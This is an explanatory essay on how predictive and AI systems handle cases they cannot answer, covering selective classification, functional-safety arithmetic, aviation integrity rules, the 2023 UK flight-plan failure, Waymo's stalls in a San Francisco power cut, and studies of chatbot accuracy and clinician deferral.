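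A later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022), covered 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. It reported an accuracy of 94.7% for disease that threatens sight. The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, for reasons that included eye disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images. A hospital can use this total to plan appointments, but to judge the program it needs a separate count of the ungradable images, because a referral for a blurred photograph doesn't show that the program detected disease.

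### When abstaining widens the gap between groups

A program can improve its overall accuracy by abstaining and still become less accurate for one group. Suppose it classifies 1,000 cases, 900 from a large group and 100 from a small one, and its designers then make it abstain whenever its confidence is below a set level.

| | Large group | Small group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with no abstention | 828 of 900 (92%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 873 of 1,000 (87%) |
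| Right, among cases answered | 700 of 720 (97%) | 20 of 60 (33%) | 720 of 780 (92%) |

Overall accuracy rises from 87% to 92%, but accuracy for the small group falls from 45% to 33%. In the large group, most of the program's mistakes are low-confidence answers, so the threshold removes them. In the small group, the program often gives wrong answers with high confidence, so the threshold removes more right answers than wrong ones.

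In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern in real data. When they tested models on five image and text datasets, abstention could widen accuracy gaps between groups and even lower the accuracy of some groups. In one dataset of waterbirds and landbirds, most of the waterbirds in the training images appeared against water, so a model could learn to rely on the background and then confidently label a waterbird on land as a landbird.

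They also proved that, under certain assumptions about how confidence is distributed, abstaining raises a program's accuracy on a group if it is right more than half the time on that group when it answers everything, and lowers it if it is right less than half the time. When they used a training method that made accuracy more equal across groups before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy for every group. So designers should fix large differences between groups before they add an abstention option.

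Requiring a minimum coverage for each group would not reveal this problem. The program in the table answers 60% of the small group's cases, which might meet the minimum, but two thirds of those answers are wrong. A useful record therefore gives both coverage and selective error for each group.

### How much the gaps could change the result

A scorer who knows nothing about the missing cases can still work out the highest and lowest overall accuracy the program could have had. Suppose a program answers 90% of cases and gets 95% of those right. It is then right in 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of all cases. If it had also answered the other 10%, it might have got none or all of them right, so its overall accuracy would have been between 85.5% and 95.5%.

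In general, with coverage c and accuracy a on the cases answered, overall accuracy lies between

ca and ca + (1 − c).

This range is 1 − c wide, which is the share of missing answers. Testing the program on a million more cases would give better estimates of c and a, but the range would still be 10 points wide. The same method works for the Brier score, where each missing forecast could have scored anything from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.189 on 77% of Li and colleagues' later questions, so its average on all of them could have been anywhere from 0.145 to 0.378. Its gaps are spread evenly across subjects, which makes both extremes very unlikely, but this is a judgement about the gaps and doesn't follow from the scores alone.

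Reasonable assumptions can narrow the range. If the program abstains when its confidence is low, and its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, it would probably be right on at most 95% of the missing cases, which lowers the upper limit to 95%. If each question has two possible answers and the program would do at least as well as a coin toss on those cases, the lower limit rises to 90.5%. Neither assumption is safe if the program is confidently wrong about a small group or if its gaps come from crashes.

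A buyer can also use the range to see when gaps could change a decision. Suppose a rival program answers every case and gets 93% right. The first program would match it by getting 75% of the missing cases right, since 85.5% + 0.10 × 75% = 93%. The buyer can then judge whether 75% is plausible. If a person handles the missing cases instead, the buyer should use that person's accuracy on them. A person who gets 80% of them right would bring the first program's total to 93.5%.

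The best way to narrow the range is to examine some of the missing cases. If the program keeps its withheld predictions, the buyer can take 100 of them at random and check how many were right. If 60 were, overall accuracy would be about 85.5% + 6% = 91.5%. The sample's margin of error is about 10 percentage points, but only a tenth of all cases are missing, so it adds only about 1 point of uncertainty to the overall figure. If the program crashed and has no withheld predictions, the buyer can run the repaired program on the missing cases or check how the fallback handled them.

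## What reliability engineering requires of systems that return undefined results

A buyer who knows a program's coverage can estimate how many cases a person will have to handle in a year. In high-stakes use, the buyer also needs to know whether the missing answers will come one at a time or all at once, and what the rest of the system will do in the meantime. A patient whose eye photograph is too blurred to grade can wait a week for a specialist, but a car whose software cannot interpret a junction must act within seconds.

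### Stopping safely or carrying on

Engineers have four common terms for what happens when part of a system fails:

- A *fail-safe* system moves to a state in which it is unlikely to hurt anyone. For example, a railway signal turns red if it loses contact with the signal box.
- A *fail-silent* component sends either a correct output or nothing.
- A *fail-stop* component stops, and the other components can detect that it has stopped.
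- A *fail-operational* system keeps working after a failure, though perhaps less well.

Fail-safe design suits a process that can stop, such as a lift or a factory press, but an aircraft's essential controls have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault, at least until the aircraft lands. This costs more because it requires a backup for whatever might fail. If two units disagree, the system can detect that one is wrong but not which, so designers often install three and use the majority result.

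The terms "fail-silent" and "fail-stop" describe a component's output, not its effect on people. Ariane 5's reference unit stopped as its designers intended. Stopping would have been sensible on the launch pad, but it was disastrous in flight.

Stopping can also be safe at one moment and unsafe the next. A self-driving car can stop safely beside a kerb but not on a level crossing. The disruption depends on how many cars stop, because one is only a nuisance but several hundred can block a city.

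### How often protection will be missing

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with electronic systems whose job is to prevent accidents. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the example of a storage tank. An ordinary control system fills it, and a separate safety system, with its own sensor, computer and valve, shuts off the flow if the tank is about to overflow. The safety system can fail in three ways that matter here:

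- Safe failure: the valve closes when there is no danger. Production stops, but nothing spills.
- Dangerous detected failure: the system could not prevent an overflow, but its self-test finds the fault and alerts the operators.
- Dangerous undetected failure: the sensor is stuck at "half full", and nobody knows until the next test or the next overflow.

The hospital alarm that stayed silent when it received a NaN had a dangerous undetected failure. If it had shown "no estimate, check the patient", the failure would have been a detected one.

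To find out how likely the system is to be broken when the tank is about to overflow, suppose that dangerous undetected failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. Engineers test the system every τ hours and repair whatever they find. At time t after a test, the chance that the system has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. This chance rises steadily from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next, so its average is half of that:

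average probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ / 2

In this example, a system has 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour and is tested once a year, so τ is 8,760 hours. The table compares a system with no self-test to one whose self-test detects 90% of dangerous failures. When the self-test detects a failure, the operators make the tank safe.

| | None detected | 90% detected and made safe |
|---|---|---|
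| Dangerous undetected failures per hour | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Average probability of failure on demand | 0.0088 | 0.00088 |
| Overflows it would fail to prevent | 1 in 114 | 1 in 1,140 |
| Average hours a year without protection | 77 | 7.7 |

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. If we consider only the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand, the self-test moves the system from level 2 (0.001 to 0.01) to level 3 (0.0001 to 0.001).

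An operator could not easily check these figures from experience. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with this failure rate would pass about 56 yearly tests before failing one. A site with 25 such components would have a failure about every two years.

The self-test helps only if somebody acts on it. Suppose the operators know the valve is stuck but keep filling the tank for a month (730 hours) while they wait for a part. The detected failures then add 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ × 730 = 0.0013 to the probability, more than the undetected failures add. If the operators stop filling the tank, the detected failures add nothing.

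The formula also assumes that the yearly test finds every hidden fault. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call this overly optimistic for many applications, because a realistic test may be impractical or dangerous. For example, testing whether a valve closes when a petrol tank overfills would mean overfilling the tank. Suppose the test misses 10% of faults, which then remain until the operator replaces the system after ten years. The other 90% contribute 0.0079 to the probability of failure on demand and the missed 10% contribute 0.0088, so the total nearly doubles to 0.017.

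### Why the formula does not fit a model's mistakes

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), limits the formula to protection systems that have to respond no more than once a year. A program that makes a prediction every second is well outside this range. For continuous operation, IEC 61508 uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead.

A more serious objection is that the arithmetic covers random hardware faults, whereas a model's errors are systematic. In *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, Lundteigen and Rausand list the assumption that times to failure follow an exponential distribution, which means that a working component is equally likely to fail in any hour. This is reasonable for many electronic parts. But naive Bayes without smoothing returns 0/0 for every yellow square, but never for a blue one. Its hourly failure rate therefore depends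 on how often yellow squares arrive, and a yearly test on the same 12 training shapes would never reveal the fault. Replacing the computer would not fix it, because the new one would run the same software.

Installing copies doesn't help either. The usual way to allow for faults that strike several units together is to assume that a share β of all failures affects every unit at once. For three units, of which at least two must work,

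average probability of failure on demand ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)² + βλτ/2.

The first term is the chance that two units fail separately, and the second is the contribution of common causes. Lundteigen and Rausand use 10⁻⁶ dangerous undetected failures an hour and a yearly test, which gives these results:

| Failures that affect all three units | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00008 |
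| 10% | 0.00050 |
| 100% | 0.0044 |

A single unit would also have a probability of 0.0044. With β at 10%, common causes already account for about seven eighths of the total. Three copies of one model given the same input belong in the last row because they all make the same mistake.

IEC 61508 addresses systematic faults mainly through rules about how engineers specify, design, review and test a system, rather than through a failure rate. A developer can also test a model on fresh cases that resemble those in real use. If the model handles n such cases without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 3/n, because a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the developer therefore needs about 3,000 cases with no failures. The result holds only while new cases resemble the tested ones.

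### Accuracy, integrity, continuity and availability

Predictive programs could copy the way satellite navigation specifies undefined results. A receiver estimates the aircraft's position, but the estimate is sometimes too uncertain to use. Aviation regulators set four requirements instead of one figure for reliability. The table shows the requirements for APV-I, a type of approach in which the satellite signal guides the aircraft both sideways and vertically towards the runway. They come from *Annex 10* (2018), published by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation.

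| Requirement | What it concerns | Figure for APV-I |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Ordinary errors | Within 16 m horizontally and 20 m vertically, 95% of the time |
| Integrity | Dangerous errors without a timely warning | A probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ in any approach, with warnings due within 10 seconds |
| Continuity | Unexpected loss of the service during the approach | A probability of at most 8 × 10⁻⁶ in any 15 seconds |
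| Availability | The share of time when the service is usable | 99% to 99.999% |

The receiver cannot know its actual error, so it calculates a bound that the error should almost never exceed. The bound depends on how many satellites are in view, where they are in the sky, and how reliable their signals are. The receiver then compares the bound with an alert limit, which for APV-I is 40 m horizontally and 50 m vertically. If the bound exceeds the limit, the receiver declares itself unusable for the approach. Four examples of vertical error show the possible results:

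| Actual error | Receiver's bound | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 30 m | Position | Normal operation |
| 5 m | 60 m | "Unusable" | Unnecessary abstention |
| 70 m | 80 m | "Unusable" | Necessary abstention |
| 70 m | 30 m | Position | Integrity failure |

If the designers doubled every bound, the receiver would catch the dangerous error in the last row, but it would also declare itself unusable in the first row, where the position was fine. ICAO fixes the maximum risk of an undetected dangerous error instead of assigning a weight to each outcome, as Chow's rule requires. The designers then have to achieve enough availability within that limit.

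Coverage, as defined earlier, doesn't distinguish availability from continuity. A pilot who finds the service unavailable before take-off can plan to use another navigation aid or airport, but one who loses it shortly before landing has to climb away and try again. An approach of 150 seconds contains ten 15-second periods, so the continuity requirement allows an unexpected loss in about 1 approach in 12,500. The integrity requirement allows a dangerous error without a warning in 1 approach in 5 million. Allowing unexpected losses 400 times as often as these errors is reasonable, because pilots practise climbing away, while an unnoticed height error of more than 50 m could fly the aircraft into the ground.

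The availability a system needs depends on its fallback. A service with 99% availability can be down for 88 hours a year, and one with 99.999% for about five minutes. ICAO says the lower availability figures are the minimum for a practical system but are too low for it to replace other navigation aids. The time allowed for a warning also varies, from five minutes for an aircraft cruising between airports to six seconds for the most demanding approaches ICAO lists.

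Availability can differ between regions, just as coverage can differ between groups of patients. EGNOS is the European service that sends aircraft corrections and warnings about satellite signals. In March 2025, it announced that its guidance for one type of approach was unavailable north of 60° latitude, an area that includes most of Finland and Norway (EGNOS, 2025). The notice gave northern airports and airlines time to plan around the outage. EGNOS announced a full recovery in July.

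A hospital could set the same four requirements for a program that monitors patients during surgery. It would specify how accurate the estimates must be, how often the program may make a dangerous error without warning, how often it may stop in the middle of an operation, and in what share of operations it must be available at the start.

### The UK flight-plan failure of 28 August 2023

NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over the United Kingdom, has a program that reads each flight plan and extracts the British part of the route for controllers. This is not prediction in the usual sense, but the program had to decide what to do when one case had no valid answer. CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for Britain's aviation regulator, explains what happened:

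1. An airline filed a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. A European system added extra waypoints, the named points that mark out a route, and sent the plan to NATS.
2. The program found the point where the flight would enter British airspace and looked for the point where it would leave. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan.
3. The next candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
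4. According to the program's calculation, the flight would now leave British airspace long before entering it. The program recognised that this was not credible and disconnected itself so that controllers would not receive corrupt data.
5. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same software and disconnected itself too.

Both systems stopped within about 20 seconds of receiving the plan. Their separate power supplies, data feeds and rooms were meant to guard against hardware faults. NATS had listed duplicate waypoint names in its design document, but the manufacturer missed the relevant logic when writing the code.

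The program had processed more than 15 million flight plans in five years without meeting this combination of circumstances. This record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1 failure in 5 million plans. At about 3 million plans a year, the record was consistent with a shutdown every 20 months.

Staff could still enter plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, compared with a typical 800 in busy periods. Controllers also had four hours of stored flight data, which became less accurate as aircraft changed their routes and speeds. NATS therefore had to restrict departures. It allowed 360 flights an hour from 11:00, then 60, and only 30 from 13:00. The restrictions could not apply to aircraft already in the air, so staff concentrated on keeping their data up to date. This part of the service had to be fail-operational. The panel found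 no reports of safety incidents resulting from the failure, but the disruption affected the journeys of more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

The repair took hours, partly because the program had not reported which flight plan caused the failure. According to NATS, the log recorded only that something had gone wrong and when. The plan stayed at the front of the queue, so each time engineers reconnected the program, it received the same plan and stopped again. It was a public holiday, and the engineer with the right expertise was at home and reached the site at 11:47, more than three hours after the failure. NATS contacted the manufacturer at 12:39 and by 12:58 had its instructions for moving the waiting messages to a separate queue. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

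NATS maintains that the program acted as it should, because it could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty and the error had interrupted the checks needed to pass the plan to a person. The manufacturer adds that the system must not lose any message, because later messages may amend earlier ones. The panel concluded instead that the design should have had a better safeguard, such as quarantining the plan.

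The panel has the better argument. A program can test whether a fault is widespread by setting aside the first bad plan, continuing with the next, and stopping if several fail in a row. Staff already corrected the few plans that the program rejected in normal operation. They could enter 60 plans an hour, so this one would have taken about a minute. Later changes to that flight would also have had to go to staff, which answers the manufacturer's concern about order. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that its design should have prevented the backup from receiving a plan that had just stopped the main system.

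### Waymo cars in San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Driverless taxis from Waymo stopped in traffic lanes and at junctions.

The cars had a rule to treat junctions with dark traffic lights as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for a reply. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

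Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to California's Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed at about noon, but the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and the assistants fell behind. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car. The confirmation requests explain some of the blocked junctions, but Waymo's figures don't show how many, because they count stops caused by traffic and other drivers as well as stops at dark signals.

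SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The hotline was a fallback for the remote assistants, and the same event had overloaded both.

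Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful because each car was following its rules, but the confirmation rule was part of the software and assumed that help would come quickly. Asking for confirmation normally delayed a car by a few seconds, but during the power cut it could block a junction. Under Chow's rule, the greater harm from asking lowered the confidence a car needed to proceed, and any car that met the lower threshold should have proceeded without asking.

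Waymo has since built an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to tell the cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask less often. This should shorten the queue. Whether asking less often is safe depends on how often a remote assistant used to tell a car not to proceed. If that happened once in 10,000 requests, the checks were mostly a waste of time, but if it happened once in 20, removing them could cause crashes. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, and none disclosed how often the assistants intervene.

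### When everything abstains at once

In both cases, a fallback that worked on ordinary days failed because too many requests reached it at once. Suppose 800 cars each need help 2% of the time, for unrelated reasons. On average, 16 need help at any moment, and more than 30 need it less than 0.1% of the time, so 30 assistants seem ample. But a power cut can leave hundreds of cars needing help within minutes. A few hours of this a year barely change the average, so a company that plans its staffing from the average will miss the risk. This kind of event is a *common-cause abstention*, in which one shared condition makes many cases lose their predictions together.

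A surge in requests for human help can quickly create a backlog. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The request rates are not public, but suppose each car asks for help once every three hours and each request takes three minutes. The assistants would receive 1,000 requests an hour and could handle 70 × 20 = 1,400. If a power cut added 800 requests an hour, the queue would grow by 400 requests an hour.

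| | Cars, ordinary hour | Cars, power cut | UK flight plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals per hour | 1,000 | 1,800 | 800 |
| Capacity of the fallback per hour | 1,400 | 1,400 | 60 |
| Waiting after one hour | Few or none | 400 | 740 |
| Wait for the next arrival | Little or none | 17 minutes | 12 hours |

The backlog grows by the difference between arrivals and capacity, and the wait is the backlog divided by capacity. An 80% rise in requests increases the wait from almost nothing to 17 minutes because requests arrive faster than the assistants can handle them. If the extra requests stopped after an hour, the assistants would need another hour to clear the backlog, since they can handle only 400 more requests an hour than they normally receive.

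The fallback's capacity also sets the minimum coverage the program needs, as it did for the hospital whose doctors could review only some of its cases. NATS staff could enter 60 of every 800 plans, or 7.5%, so the fallback was adequate if the program handled at least 92.5%. But the program's coverage fell from nearly 100% to zero in 20 seconds.

NATS estimated that manual entry at 80% of the automatic rate would need about 200 extra people and cost £10.75 million a year. The extra staff would cover their cost only if they prevented a failure like that of August 2023 every seven to nine years. NATS also expected manual entry to cause more typing errors, and the panel agreed that such a large increase in staff was not justified.

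Keeping the requests from arriving together is usually cheaper. In the example with the cars, halving the extra requests would bring the total down to 1,400 an hour, just within the assistants' capacity. An operator can also reduce demand early, as NATS did by limiting departures. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the requests surged, when many cars were already waiting. At the city's hearing, it explained the delay by saying it wanted passengers to finish their journeys. That is a reasonable aim, but an operator can stop accepting new passengers while it completes existing trips.

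A fallback should also survive whatever disabled the main system. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut disrupted mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, although Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. Some of Waymo's facilities had lost power by 3 pm. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, observed that some stopped cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so an assistant who dealt with one car at a time might clear the wrong one first.

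For software, the equivalent precaution is to write the backup differently from the main program. NATS does this for its most critical systems, such as radar and radio, but told the panel that the cost of developing and checking a second program was the main obstacle elsewhere. A much simpler backup may be enough, since a program that could only pass a flight plan to a person would not have made the same mistake about Deauville.

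### What AI standards and the EU AI Act ask for

Standards bodies have begun to apply functional safety to AI. *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a 2024 technical report, describes designs in which a separate function supervises a model, keeps its output within safe limits, or switches to a backup. It offers only guidance. *ISO/PAS 8800*, also from 2024, concerns AI in road vehicles and covers both systematic errors in a model and random faults in its hardware. Neither document is legally binding by itself, but a regulator or customer can require a company to follow either one.

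Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. High-risk systems include many used for hiring, credit scoring and medical diagnosis. Providers can choose how to meet this requirement, and the article allows them to use technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Article 14, on human oversight, also requires that people be able to interrupt a system and bring it to a safe stop, where appropriate.

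As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so a provider needs to check which timetable is in force.

Article 15 sets no minimum coverage and does not specify how much capacity the fallback needs. NATS had a backup system and a manual procedure, and Waymo had remote assistants and an emergency hotline, so either company could have passed an inspection that only checked whether a backup plan existed. An inspector would learn more by asking how many cases an hour the fallback can handle and what happens if every case arrives at once.

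## Whether a tool that sometimes cannot answer can be trusted

*Trust* is a user's willingness to act on a tool's output without checking each answer. A tool is *trustworthy* for a given use if people who rely on it in that way are seldom harmed by its mistakes. Users don't always trust the tools that deserve it, and a hospital's nurses can ignore a sound program and its well-staffed fallback, or everyone there can trust a poor one. Some philosophers reserve the word "trust" for people, who can betray us, and say that we merely rely on tools, but the question of when that reliance is reasonable stays the same.

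A frost forecast that misses one frost in ten is good enough for choosing a coat but not for protecting an orchard, so a tool can be trustworthy for one use and not for another. Raising people's trust in a bad tool makes them worse off. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests chatbots in public partly for this reason. Its *A benchmark for AI to build trust* aims for public trust to rest on evidence rather than marketing. Trust can also be too low. A fruit grower who deletes a forecasting app after its first "no forecast" loses its help on the nights when it would have been right.

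### Four premises

The argument for trusting a tool that sometimes cannot answer has four premises:

1. The answers it gives are reliable enough for the use.
2. It detects most of the cases it cannot handle.
3. It reports those cases so that the user notices.
4. A fallback can deal with them in time.

If all four conditions hold, nearly every case gets either a good answer from the tool or a timely one from another source. So sometimes failing to answer is not by itself a reason to distrust the tool.

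The argument is valid, but "enough", "most" and "in time" each stand for a number, and the losses add up. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and its program cannot give an answer for 100 of them.

| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Beyond the program | 100 |
| Detected by the program (90%) | 90 |
| Noticed by a nurse (80% of those) | 72 |
| Handled correctly and in time (90% of those) | 65 |

Although each rate looks respectable, about 35 of the 100 patients are missed. The ten that the program fails to detect also undermine the first premise, because they receive ordinary-looking predictions. If the program is wrong about 9 of the other 900 patients and all ten of these, its selective error is 19 in 910, or 2.1%, rather than 1%.

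### Right once and right every time

Most tests of language models measure whether a model can solve hard problems, but people who rely on a model daily also need it to get easy questions right every time. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduced an exam in November 2026 that measures whether a model consistently solves simple tasks and slight variations of them. The exam has 544 elementary prompts, in text and images, covering 20 basic capabilities. In one, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign.

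Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, as it was right every time on 92.4% of the families of related prompts. When one success per family was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%. So the leading models can do nearly all of these tasks, but even the best one sometimes fails at tasks it can do.

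Rojas is too pessimistic in taking the score to mean that the best model gets roughly one in thirteen easy questions wrong, because a single wrong answer fails a whole family. The share of wrong answers depends on how the mistakes are distributed across families. If each family needed ten correct answers and mistakes were random, a model that was right 99.2% of the time would score about 92.4%. A model that was always right on 92.4% of families and right half the time on the rest would get the same score with 96.2% of its answers right. Someone who asked one easy question a day would get a wrong answer about every four months from the first model and about every four weeks from the second.

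Neither rate matters much to a person settling a bet. But a program that chains 100 such answers, each depending on the last, would finish without a mistake only about 45% of the time at 99.2% accuracy per answer. The first premise can therefore be true when a person asks a model single questions but false when the same model works unattended.

### Wrong answers in a confident tone

A model that is right 96% of the time would still be easy to use safely if it flagged the other 4%, but results from the charity Full Fact suggest that chatbots often don't flag their errors. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) covers ten weeks in which the charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day, from simple facts to contested matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive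 questions. But some gave outdated figures as current, or gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

The Turkish broadcaster's report TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* lists examples from the five chatbots, which were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek:

- Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several gave the right year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others.
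- On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.
- Asked how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026, Gemini once took the total up to 1 August and subtracted July's arrivals. The subtraction was correct, but the result of 12,210 still included the arrivals on 1 August.

Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the main problem was tone, because an answer sounds equally confident whether it is right, out of date or about something that has not happened yet.

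These mistakes need different checks. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check could catch the football mistake, because the answers vary, but it might well miss the wrong prime minister. If a model was trained mostly on text from Starmer's time in office, that text strongly supports its answer, and it may repeat the answer every time. The program needs to identify this as a question whose answer changes, and look it up. Morris called on AI companies to make their models check live, authoritative sources for such facts. The boat figure is even harder to catch, because the source was current and the model misused it.

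The benchmark cannot give a general error rate because it has only 22 questions, which fact-checkers chose for their public importance. In an earlier trial, which began in February 2026, Full Fact asked several chatbots about false claims circulating online and found 39 major errors in five months, including AI-generated images that the chatbots identified as real. Without the total number of answers, this count doesn't give an error rate either. The benchmark and the trial are better evidence that confident errors still occur than of how common they are.

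Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports a similar result from a larger test, in which the Open Data Institute sent models more than 22,000 prompts about British public services. The models rarely responded that they had no answer. This finding does not apply to all of the newest models, which vary widely in how often they withhold a wrong answer. Several of the tested models were small or already old when the institute published the results in February 2026.

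When a tool fails to detect its own mistakes, users cannot easily catch them. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* covers a test by the company Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. The answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so the exact rates may not be reliable. But if the pattern is real, readers who judge answers by how professional they look will tend to trust the ones with errors.

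### How users respond when a tool abstains

Even if the program detects a case it cannot handle, somebody has to notice its message, and hospital staff already receive too many alerts. In one month in the intensive care units of a California hospital, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded more than 2.5 million monitor alarms from 461 patients. They checked over 12,000 of the alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false. Nurses who hear that many false alarms learn to respond slowly or not at all, a problem called alarm fatigue.

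Alarm fatigue puts the second and third premises in conflict. Suppose again that the program can't handle 100 of 1,000 patients. On a strict setting it flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100, and nurses act on 90% of the flags, so they catch 72. On a more sensitive setting it flags 400 patients, including 95 of the 100, but nurses act on only 60% of the flags, so they catch 57, which is 15 fewer than on the strict setting.

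What the message contains also matters. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested an assumption made by many researchers, that a person who receives a case from an AI system performs as well as a person working alone. In the study, 198 people recruited online judged whether each of 80 photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI system had deferred on all 80, meaning it had passed them to a person, but the participants did not know this. Each photograph came with one of four messages. The accuracies for the two messages that included a prediction are approximate because they are calculated from published averages.

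| Message | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | About 56% |
| The AI deferred, and its prediction | About 59% |

Participants did better when they were told only that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues think this made them concentrate harder, though the study did not record how long they took. Showing participants the AI's prediction made them do worse. The researchers had chosen photographs on which the AI was right half the time, and its wrong predictions misled people more than its right ones helped them. On the photographs that the AI got wrong, participants who saw only its prediction scored 41.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This is a reason not to show an expert reviewer a program's withheld guess, at least until the reviewer has made a decision, although Bondi and colleagues doubted that the same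 pattern would hold for experts or for other tasks.

A tool can also give an answer and express doubt about it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers opened with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. A company that measured only its users' trust would have removed the phrase that helped them answer correctly.

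The most worrying result comes from *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), a study of 259 clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians read the records of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous difficulty in breathing that can have several causes at once. For each patient, they decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic lung disease. An AI model scored each cause from 0 to 100.

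Every clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the model's scores. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any score that would probably mislead them. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. They hid every wrong score and a few correct ones, so this mechanism was better than any a hospital could build. The table covers only decisions for which the score was marked for hiding.

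| | No AI | Misleading scores shown | Misleading scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave a treatment the patient did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Omitted a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the misleading scores removed almost all of the increase in unnecessary treatment but none of the increase in missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have interpreted a missing score as "no diagnosis". A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure may treat the pneumonia and move on. The visible causes may also have come to mind more easily. Before continuing, clinicians in this group had to tick a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but this single warning did not prevent the problem.

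The stall warning on Air France 447 also stopped when it had no valid data, but the pilots got no explanation. Here clinicians received a message explaining why there was no answer, and they still missed more treatments.

The study has weaknesses. All the clinicians judged the patients without AI first, so tiredness may explain part of the later decline. The drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% could also be due to chance, though the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. The researchers report finding an issue with the survey's selection procedure after collecting the data. Clinicians may also take more care with a real patient than with a survey that pays them with a $50 gift card.

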